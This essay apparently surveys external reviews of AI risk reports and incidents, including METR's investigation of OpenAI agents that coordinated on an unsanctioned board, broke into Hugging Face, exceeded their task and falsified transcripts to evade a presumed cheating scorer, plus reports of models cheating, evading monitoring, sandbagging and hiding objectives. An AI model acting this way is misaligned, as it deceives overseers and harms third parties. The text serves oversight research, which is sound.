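METR read the pilot report with and without the redactions Anthropic planned for the public version. It considered how much Anthropic was removing, whether the stated reasons were right, whether secrecy was worth the loss of transparency, and whether any hidden passage affected METR's disagreements. It found the redactions reasonable but asked Anthropic to summarise what it had removed about differences between its models. Anthropic then stated in the public version that it had shared an estimate of effective compute with METR. Readers can't see the estimate, but they know that this step depends on it.

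A report can omit important information without redacting it, so checking the redactions is not enough. In the later review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR examined five redacted passages and thought that publishing them would not have significantly improved public understanding of the risk. But Anthropic had also given METR information in private correspondence and left it out of the report. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included that information.

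METR grades a disagreement as critical if it is likely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim without affecting that conclusion, and a minor issue is very unlikely to affect it. For example, METR thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that takes a vote over 1,000 attempts. This contradicts part of Anthropic's first claim, but METR graded the disagreement as minor because such a scaffold would be impractical and an AI system would probably need to be far more capable to pose a sabotage risk.

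The published grades can reflect a better report than the one the reviewer first received. An earlier version of the pilot review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, after Anthropic fixed many of the problems. The fixes improved the report, but readers who want to know how reliable a developer's unreviewed work is also need the earlier count.

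### The Opus 4.6 report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) has two versions. Anthropic shared a draft of its report on 11 February, and METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR updated its review to match. METR published both versions on 12 March, so readers can see what changed.

Anthropic's argument changed after the pilot. In 2025 its first general claim was that the model was unreliable at complex work. For Opus 4.6, three of the four general claims concerned the model's goals and whether Anthropic would detect dangerous ones. The table shows whether METR agreed with each claim in METR's February and March versions.

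| Anthropic's claim about Opus 4.6 | February | March |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals | Agree | Agree |
| 3. The model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from the assessment | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 4. Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning, together with safeguards, make ambitious harmful actions very difficult | Agree | Agree |

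On the first claim, METR objected that Anthropic considered mainly reinforcement learning as a source of misalignment, although earlier stages of training could also cause it. METR withdrew this objection after Anthropic revised the report. In total, the revisions led METR to remove two significant and six minor issues.

The second claim is about what Anthropic's assessment found, which records can establish. The third is about what the assessment could have missed, and rewriting the report made no difference to that. METR expected the model to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this recognition affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught. While measuring time horizons, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though the comparison is loose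 because it used different infrastructure and detection procedures for the two models. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. These findings suggested that the assessment might have missed other, more serious behaviour, although none of them showed dangerous goals.

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers were reassuring. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training environments that rewarded a model for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments, but that people had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying than in the rest. In response, METR downgraded an issue from significant to minor.

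SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out suspicious side tasks during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better at this than earlier models. In another answer, it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower, neither of which was in the report. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

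METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, even though it was uncertain about the third claim. It said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new demonstrations of capability. It also based its impression of the model's abilities partly on its own time horizon measurements and on preliminary results from unreleased tests. But METR had also found in its own tests that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade monitoring with its reasoning turned off, and it expected that Opus 4.6 probably could as well.

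A reviewer reading the report before release would not have had the evidence from public use. That evidence is also better at ruling out open misbehaviour than the covert sabotage the report was about, since successful sabotage might go unnoticed.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's other major objection to the Opus 4.6 report was that Anthropic had very little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do on its own. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improved scaffolding and tools.

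The original answers were less clear. Three people had said this was likely, and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five, and METR wrote in March that all of them had then changed their answers. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

The same survey was the main evidence in a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, where Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this section in May and reported that Anthropic had counted one of the five employees as giving a negative answer, although that employee had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different".

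| Stage | Below 50% | Likely, or already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Anthropic's summary | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| METR's corrected count after the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, so the follow-up was much more likely to lower the count than to raise it. Any of the other 11 who had misread the question in the opposite direction would have kept their original answer. For the May review, METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, and saw no reason in them to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

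The bigger problem was the set of answer options, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same option as one who thought it was 1%. Even if all 16 employees had chosen that option from the start, the result would not have supported a claim that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people enter any percentage.

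METR also objected to the wording. Employees read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. The table with the crucial question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have lowered their estimates. METR also doubted that employees could make such estimates accurately, given its own trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity.

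Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for research in other dangerous fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, for example one based on comparing AI systems' performance with experts' in each field. Anthropic also treated full automation as the danger point. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up research before then, if it did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

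METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the original report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own test results and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. Anthropic's correspondence also provided meaningful evidence, but METR did not consider it sufficient without the external evidence.

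The lack of such reports is stronger evidence about research capability than the lack of incidents is about sabotage. If a publicly available model could do most of the research in a scientific field, some of its users would probably notice and say so.

In this review, METR called an issue critical only if it made METR disagree with the report's conclusion. It graded no issues as critical, but it had accepted the conclusion for other reasons, so the grades don't establish that the report's evidence was sound. METR said that without the external evidence it would have asked for much more information and might have graded some issues as critical. A decision-maker who wants to know whether a developer has proved its case should therefore look separately at the rating for the evidence and the rating for the conclusion.

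METR had listed no later review of a developer's risk report by 6 October 2026. Anthropic published another risk report in August. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an external review but had not, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

### Reviewing a safety case from outside

A review can also begin without an invitation if the developer has published its argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Six people worked on the review for about one day a week over three months. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise,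 the reviewers relied on public documents.

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for building and examining safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers look for "defeaters", which are doubts that could undermine a step in the argument. The goal is to leave no credible doubt that could change the conclusion.

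Google DeepMind's argument has a simple structure. Let H be severe harm by a misaligned model, S the ability to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans, and A basic situational awareness, which is the model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Then

H requires S and A

The model lacks S or A

Therefore, no H

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Google DeepMind supported the first with published work and a threat analysis, and the second with tests on which the model did poorly.

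Barrett and colleagues disputed the first premise with examples of people who caused great damage without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, a faulty software change at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with access to an important system made one bad change, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

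The CrowdStrike case is a good counterexample to Google DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind's safety case did not define severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight Capital is a weaker counterexample because its loss was less than half the financial threshold. Although both incidents were accidents and can't tell us how easily a model could cause such damage on purpose, they show that a single harmful change can get past ordinary oversight, so the first premise needs a better argument.

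For the second premise, they considered how strongly the test results supported each claim. If C is the claim and E the evidence, the relevant comparison is

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

A ratio well above 1 means that the results would be much more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Barrett and colleagues did not calculate ratios because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks Google DeepMind designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth it would need to cause harm in actual use. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. Google DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

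Barrett and colleagues also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against relying on the safety case. In one, they challenged the use of the test results. In another, they challenged the reliance on human oversight, because AI systems can work faster and produce more than people can realistically check. In the third, they argued that testing a product can't justify a high-risk deployment without evidence about the company's processes and organisation. Industries such as aviation also require this evidence.

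Some of these criticisms were hard to interpret because the reviewers relied on what Google DeepMind had published. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it only as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard appropriate to a deployment decision. They found no detailed model of the system and its surroundings, no full analysis of hazards, and no account of which teams would use the model, though Google DeepMind may have had these documents without publishing them. They also could not discover the kinds of problems METR learned about through correspondence, such as a flawed experiment or a survey answer the developer had miscounted.

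Barrett and colleagues couldn't request the missing material, so they spent part of their time producing their own versions of it, including an analysis of how the model could cause harm. This had some value, since it kept the developer's view of the risks from shaping theirs. They wrote that closer contact with the developer would have let them reject the safety case early and ask for the missing documents before doing any further work.

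## Reconstructing an incident from its records

Barrett and colleagues had only what Google DeepMind chose to publish. In the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outside researchers read the agents' transcripts and messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings and, unusually, describes in detail how they received the evidence and what was wrong with it.

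### The incident and the terms

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI system can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Many had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way, and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on what METR calls an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked. Hugging Face shut the remaining agents out on 13 July.

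The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI defined the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July and agreed seven questions with them:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
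3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did that change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

By the end, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI calls a "highly-persistent internal model", which the investigators could not query. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to request each dataset. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

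### How the evidence changed over three visits

The original plan was a single two-day visit at the end of July. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When the investigators asked for more, it added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. (The agents had split files into hundreds or thousands of entries each, so the 1.2 million entries amount to only about 70,000 messages and files.) The first draft of the report warned that the investigators couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

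OpenAI had chosen these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. Such transcripts can show what particular agents did, but not reliably how many others did the same. On their second visit, in early August, the investigators measured how much was missing by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, only three came from an agent whose transcript they had. A closer search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and found the share was roughly 30%.

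The check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events, so comparing them could reveal gaps in either one. It also led OpenAI to provide more data. On 3 August the investigators had proposed a broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the limitation. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying the full request would take substantial extra time. After the investigators reported in their second draft that most of the relevant activity was probably missing, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger set.

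For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts of both models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time an AI reader traced 93 of them to the exact actions that had written them. It linked six more to an agent or script in the dataset and failed to identify the source of one.

METR concludes that the agents in its dataset produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it. A sample of 100 with one miss doesn't quite support the first figure, because the true share could be as low as about 94.5%. The sample also can't reveal agents that communicated only elsewhere. Even so, the final dataset was far more complete than the previous one.

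The fuller data changed the investigators' account of the incident as well as the margins of error. They had taken "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in some large project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They had also been unsure whether a name on the board always referred to the same agent, and after tracing messages to their authors they found that it usually did. After the second visit they still could not tell how sophisticated the coordination was. They did not discover until the third visit that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

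The investigators also had to estimate when each action happened, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Some agents had seen the real time, for instance by checking the computer's clock. The investigators used these known times as fixed points and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 of the known times one by one and predicted each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes.

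This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, since known times tend to cluster and are easy to predict from each other. The worst error was about nine hours. But OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them. We can probably trust the order of events over hours and days, but not always the order in which two agents had the same idea.

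### Missing activity

Most of the transcripts in the final set were still missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset, which erased recent activity from the transcript. METR estimates that resets removed 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Some transcripts also ended too early. In one case, the board contained a message that an agent had apparently posted two hours after its transcript stopped.

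Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. METR also did not establish which cheating methods the agents finally used when they submitted their answers, partly because some transcripts were missing their endings.

The agents also used channels other than the main board. OpenAI estimated that the board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same internal system. The investigators found this estimate consistent with what they saw but did not check it carefully. They also found some agents passing files to each other through outside services.

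The largest gap in the records is at the beginning. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system that the agents had been using to communicate, which erased an earlier board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date. It shows an agent on 26 June coming across a board that other agents are already using. OpenAI attested that no critical steps were missing between then and 6 July, but the investigators can't tell from the records provided how the agents first came to coordinate.

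### Transcripts that the agents altered

Counting runs can reveal missing ones, but not false entries in a complete transcript, which may look like any other entry. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but the mistake gave the agents a reason to falsify their records. They succeeded in parts of at least 96 transcripts (about 7%), where the recorded action or result does not match what happened.

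Every successful alteration the investigators found was a small test and easy to spot. Many agents also wanted to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, but the investigators found none that succeeded. METR argues that if agents had falsified records on a large scale and hidden the evidence, there would probably also be moderately serious cases, and it saw none. The argument is sensible, but it relies on the search detecting such cases, and the search missed several alterations the investigators knew about, including one by the agent that founded the board. The true share is therefore probably above 7%, and METR says it can't rule out subtler falsification.

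According to Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, provider-controlled logs should expose an agent's false account of its own actions. The provider controlled these logs, but they still contained some of the false accounts.

The investigators could also compare the recorded actions with what agents wrote on the board, where they announced and discussed their methods, and in their chains of thought. A search found no evidence that agents planned to manipulate the chain of thought itself. If the agents had kept their methods out of their reasoning, the altered transcripts would have been much harder to find.

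The copy of the message board may also be unreliable. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any way that matters, because the attempts it saw had failed and the agents had little reason to try. But METR had no transcripts from those last days.

### AI readers from the incident itself

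Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so three people could not have read them in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It ran twelve searches over the full set for behaviour such as joining the attack, deceiving people or thinking about alerting a human, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators didn't have time to absorb much of what it wrote for three of the searches.

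Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One AI reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

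METR found no instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but isn't confident that it would have noticed one. The model may have had a conflict of interest, if the term applies to a model, because copies of it had taken part in the incident. Using another developer's model would have reduced that risk, but not the risk of ordinary errors.

The problem affects some findings more than others. A person can read a few dozen of the agents' messages and confirm that they coordinated. It is much harder to confirm that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people, or that none tried to alert a human, because these findings depend on what the AI reader did not flag. The search for attempts to alert a human returned ten hits, of which three to six were real cases in which an agent considered doing so but did not. METR published no estimate of what share of real cases the searches found, so the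 results can't be turned into an upper bound on how often either behaviour occurred.

The investigation was also not strictly a read-only review, because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two systems under review, as a reading tool. METR calls some of its work experiments, but those it describes are analyses of existing records, such as tracing messages to their authors. None of them involved putting an agent back into a similar situation to see what it would do. All the evidence about how the agents behaved came from runs that OpenAI had already made.

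### What the records established

The investigation is most convincing on collaboration, because the agents' messages are a direct record of it. They include assignments, replies, shared files and requests to hold off while another agent finished something. The sequence of events is also well supported, and the transcripts match Hugging Face's report of when it cut off access. The count of 700 attackers is less certain because it is based on an AI reader's labels, but even with a sizeable error, hundreds of agents would still have taken part.

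The transcripts also corrected the public account of why the agents did it. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* described the goal as stealing test solutions. It cited a forensic analysis in which Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. A victim's logs can show which files an intruder opened, but investigators have to guess the intruder's purpose from them.

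The investigators could read what the agents wrote before joining the attack. They had AI readers label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the attack's busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
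| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI readers had to choose one main motive for each agent, they labeled about 60% as trying to understand the scorer and about 30% as trying to find solutions or records. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Some agents were evidently trying to steal solutions, but the earlier account had left out what seems to have been the more common motive.

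Most of these agents also knew, or at least wrote, that they were going beyond their task. In a smaller sample of transcripts, the investigators found no agent that concluded the test was meant to include hacking Hugging Face. One declined to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and other agents were already taking part.

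Two of the report's conclusions go beyond describing what happened. The first is that the agents together reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone. Nobody observed what a lone agent would have done, and METR concedes that the claim is hard to judge without further experiments. It is safest for cases where an agent sacrificed its own run so that others could learn from the outcome, because a lone agent would have had nobody to pass the lesson to.

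The second is the answer to the seventh question, that the test contributed to the misbehaviour. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks wrote that they were looking for other routes because the intended one was impossible. That makes the explanation plausible. To measure how much the impossible tasks mattered, someone would have to run the same models on a version of the test without them.

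### The dispute over independence

The agreement with OpenAI excluded some of the most important questions. The investigators were not to assess whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. The question about the test's contribution was in scope because OpenAI had asked for it to be included.

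Some readers argued that an investigation on these terms shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI had set the dates, supplied the data and kept the right to remove any non-public information. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Any future access would depend on its goodwill, which gave the investigators a reason not to offend it. Another objection was that the agents were already coordinating by the first day the investigation covered, so the investigators should have insisted on seeing earlier records or withdrawn.

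METR had conceded part of this in a footnote. The investigators say their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions were affected by knowing that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, but they stand by their substantive claims. They had agreed with OpenAI beforehand that they could describe the scope and terms in general, and the report opens with a statement that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the chain of thought to thirty, so the report paraphrases other passages and marks them as paraphrases.

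The critics' point about scope seems stronger than their point about redaction. Readers can make some allowance for a redaction that the report discloses, but disclosing that investigators weren't allowed to pursue a question doesn't answer it. However, the investigators were free to criticize the evidence they received. They told OpenAI that its selection of transcripts left out most of the relevant activity, and they got the rest, though OpenAI decided whether to fill such gaps.

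### What a full investigation would need

METR had set out a more ambitious plan in late July, around the time it agreed to the investigation. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to establish what the agents had done and what in their training had caused it. The table compares the access METR thought this would require with the access the investigators had at OpenAI.

| Access in METR's plan | Access at OpenAI |
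|---|---|
| Running all the models involved and reproducing the behaviour in similar situations | No access to the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol used for analysis |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
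| Ablations, in which someone removes part of the training data to see how behaviour changes | Outside the scope |

The missing items correspond closely to the excluded questions. Staff interviews produced leads on some of these questions. Several researchers said the models had tended to improvise message boards since at least May, which suggests a wider pattern. One pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why the agents followed each other's assignments. Following up either lead would require access to the training data.

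The records are even less useful for judging whether the agents would have done something worse. Some did hold back. One agent vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as social engineering, and another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. But an agent that holds back under one set of pressures might not do so under others.

METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and it allowed for narrower ones that would give the public basic facts sooner. The six days at OpenAI fit the narrower kind. METR later had much longer at Anthropic, but for a report on how quickly the company's AI development is accelerating. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, that report, one of two METR published on 5 November 2026, drew on internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. The Indian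 Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes it as separate from METR's probe of the hacking incidents.

Anthropic's account of incidents in which models reached the open internet during tests shows how much searching such a probe could involve. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It had disclosed three in July, and in August it discovered the fourth, which dated from January.

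Even with more time at OpenAI, the investigators could not have rerun the main model. OpenAI said that after the incident it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. The precaution is understandable, since the model had just helped break into another company, but it means nobody can test an explanation of the model's behaviour by rerunning it unless OpenAI restores access.

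## When the reviewer has to run the system

The investigators at OpenAI had to leave some explanations untested because nobody could run the main model again. Much smaller reviews can also require running a model again. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes how it repaired two problems in which it found faults in January 2026. Both were in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics questions. In one case the fault was in the grader, so Epoch AI regraded the answers it already had and found that five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. In the other, the question itself was wrong. The existing answers couldn't show how a model would do on the corrected question, so Epoch AI put it to every model that had scored over 10% on that tier, and only two solved it.

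### What a new run adds

The most obvious reason to run a system is to test it under a new condition, such as the corrected question. Another is to draw out more of what it can do. Epoch AI noticed that models increasingly exceeded their token limit on FrontierMath. The logs showed that the limit was stopping them, but not what they would have done with more tokens. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold and reran a selection of recent, high-scoring models.

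Repeated trials help with tasks that a model completes only occasionally. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that a model solves 5% of the time will probably look impossible after one attempt, but 32 attempts have an 81% chance of including a success. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* used 32 runs of GPT-5 and concluded that 100 more attempts would not uncover many newly solvable problems. After adding its runs of other models, Epoch AI estimated that the models then available could probably solve less than 70% of the problems between them, however often they tried. This upper bound has much better support than a single score could give it, but it does not cover later models.

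A reviewer who can run a system can also change one factor and hold the rest fixed. For example, running GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with one of OpenAI's two scaffold changes at a time would separate their effects.

### The search for a hidden objective

Ordinary records may contain no sign of a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find such a behaviour. They trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, which score replies during training, and then trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

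Four teams tried to discover the model's hidden objective. The three that had the model's weights and samples of its training data succeeded, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API and failed despite extensive efforts.

The teams' methods included behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Behavioural tests require running the model, and so do interpretability tools in normal use, because the internal activity they examine occurs only when the model processes text. Analysing the training data only requires reading it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the teams' success largely to the training data, so the most valuable method may have been one that didn't involve running the model.

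However, the experiment can't show that reading would have been enough, because every team that had the data could also run the model. The experiment also can't separate the value of the data from that of the weights, since the same three teams had both. With only four teams, luck is a serious possibility. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only the API.

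Even a successful search of the data shows only what the developer was trying to train the model to do. To learn whether the training worked, someone has to look at the model's behavior, in existing transcripts or in new runs.

### Later auditing games

Human teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, but an AI agent can be restarted without that knowledge. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic's researchers gave the same puzzle to an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved it 13% of the time, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and the data search were both key to solving the puzzle, so this replication supports combining a review of existing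 material with running the model. The researchers had used this puzzle while developing the agent, so its success rate may not carry over to other models. Anthropic has since released an open version of the model, built on Llama 3.3 70B, along with its training data.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it made ten guesses about the model's behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

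| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues many pieces of raw text written by another AI | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes what a user might say next, from many starting points | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the model continues replies whose opening words another AI has chosen | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
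| Honesty steering: the tool alters the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Results varied widely around the averages. With text completion, the agent found the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of investigations when the model had learned it from documents describing it. When the model had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the tools' advantage largely disappeared. An auditor who finds nothing therefore can't use a single detection rate to estimate how likely the model is to have a hidden behaviour. The comparison also can't show how much reading training data helps, because none of the tools gave the agent any.

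One of the hidden behaviours was to give Anthropic researchers only enthusiastic praise while treating everyone else normally. An agent that never claimed to work at Anthropic got only normal responses. With user sampling, the model produced messages from imaginary Anthropic researchers, and when the agent sent those messages back, the model responded with praise. A log of conversations with other users, however long, would not have shown this behaviour.

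Two other games suggest that detection depends heavily on whether a model hides what it is doing. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent examine five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. They identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), two of five models were trained to underperform deliberately. The auditors classified one of the five correctly after querying the models and using probes for deception, and two after they were also able to train the models further. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Results from one team of auditors can't establish a reliable detection rate, but they are a reason not to treat access to a model as proof that an audit would have found sandbagging.

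### Is querying a model enough?

At the start of 2024, outside auditors of leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could only send inputs and see outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that this was too little. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess which ones matter and may miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers. They also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

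Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have two further kinds of access. White-box access lets them examine the model's internal workings and train it further, which can reveal dormant abilities. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, much the same material as a read-only review uses. Auditors with only this second kind of access can't run even a simple set of test questions on the model. Casper and colleagues wanted it to supplement testing rather than replace it.

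Later that year, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system. This is compatible with the view that more access is better. The team that had only an API failed, which fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but this is the result of only one team.

In AuditBench, the best tools were black-box ones, and the white-box tools helped mainly with the easier models. But the black-box tools included ways of controlling the model's text that many public chat products don't offer. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditing agent, which used some tools too rarely and couldn't always tell a real clue from noise. A more skilled auditor might benefit more from the white-box tools.

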